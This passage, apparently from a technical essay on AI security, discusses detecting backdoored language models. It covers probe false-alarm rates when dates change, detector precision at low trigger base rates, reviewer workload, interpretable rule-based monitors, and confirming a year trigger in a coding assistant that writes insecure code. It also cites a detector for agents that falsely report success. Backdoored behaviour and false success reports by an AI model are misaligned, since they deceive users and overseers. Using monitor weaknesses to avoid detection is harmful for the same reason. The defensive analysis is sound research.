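The guarantee also holds only while the traffic stays the same. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) tested probes for harmful prompts on a small Llama model, with thresholds set for 1% false alarms on prompts that all gave the same date. When the date changed, false alarms stayed between 0.6% and 1.3% on average for probes in the first half of the model's layers, but the shifts were larger in deeper layers. Someone looking for a date trigger could mistake such a shift for a backdoor, so they should run the same test on a clean model, as Anthropic did with Claude 2.

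A detector's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) is just as hard to carry over. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a lightweight detector for AI agents that wrongly report success. When it flags 10% of runs, it finds 72% of the false reports, and half its flags are correct. These figures imply that about 7% of runs were false reports. If backdoor triggers occurred ten times in a million requests, a detector with the same detection and false-alarm rates would catch about seven of them and raise about 54,000 false alarms.

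### What a flag should lead to

How to handle flagged requests depends on the filter's false alarm rate. If a filter with a 5% rate blocked every request it flagged, it would refuse one harmless request in 20, so it should only send flagged requests for further checks. Blocking is more reasonable at 0.05%, especially if a missed attack could do serious harm.

At an illustrative five minutes per flag, a human reviewer needs about 42 hours for 500 flags and about 830 hours for 10,000. The reviewer also needs to know why the detector raised the alarm, because the coding assistant's insecure function looks much like a secure one. *GateWatch* (2026) addresses this by monitoring a model with short logical rules that a person can read. Its rules reached 95.5% accuracy, compared with 89.4% for a probe built on sparse autoencoder features, but the best ordinary activation probe was more accurate than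 either.

For many flags, a more specific automated check would be a better next step. With the coding assistant, the defender could rerun the flagged prompt with a different year and check both answers with a security scanner. If only one answer contains a vulnerability, and repeated runs give the same result, the year is probably part of a trigger.

One confirmed case can also make later detection easier. Tyagi (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied whether one to three verified examples of misbehaviour are enough to train a reliable probe. With so few, adding many normal examples generally worked better than adding an equal number. Keenan and colleagues suggest that functional attribution could also use a confirmed anomaly, by treating a new output as more suspicious if its loss rises and falls with that of the anomaly. Once a trigger is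 confirmed, though, the defender should stop relying on the model for that kind of work, since it may have other triggers that no detector has flagged.
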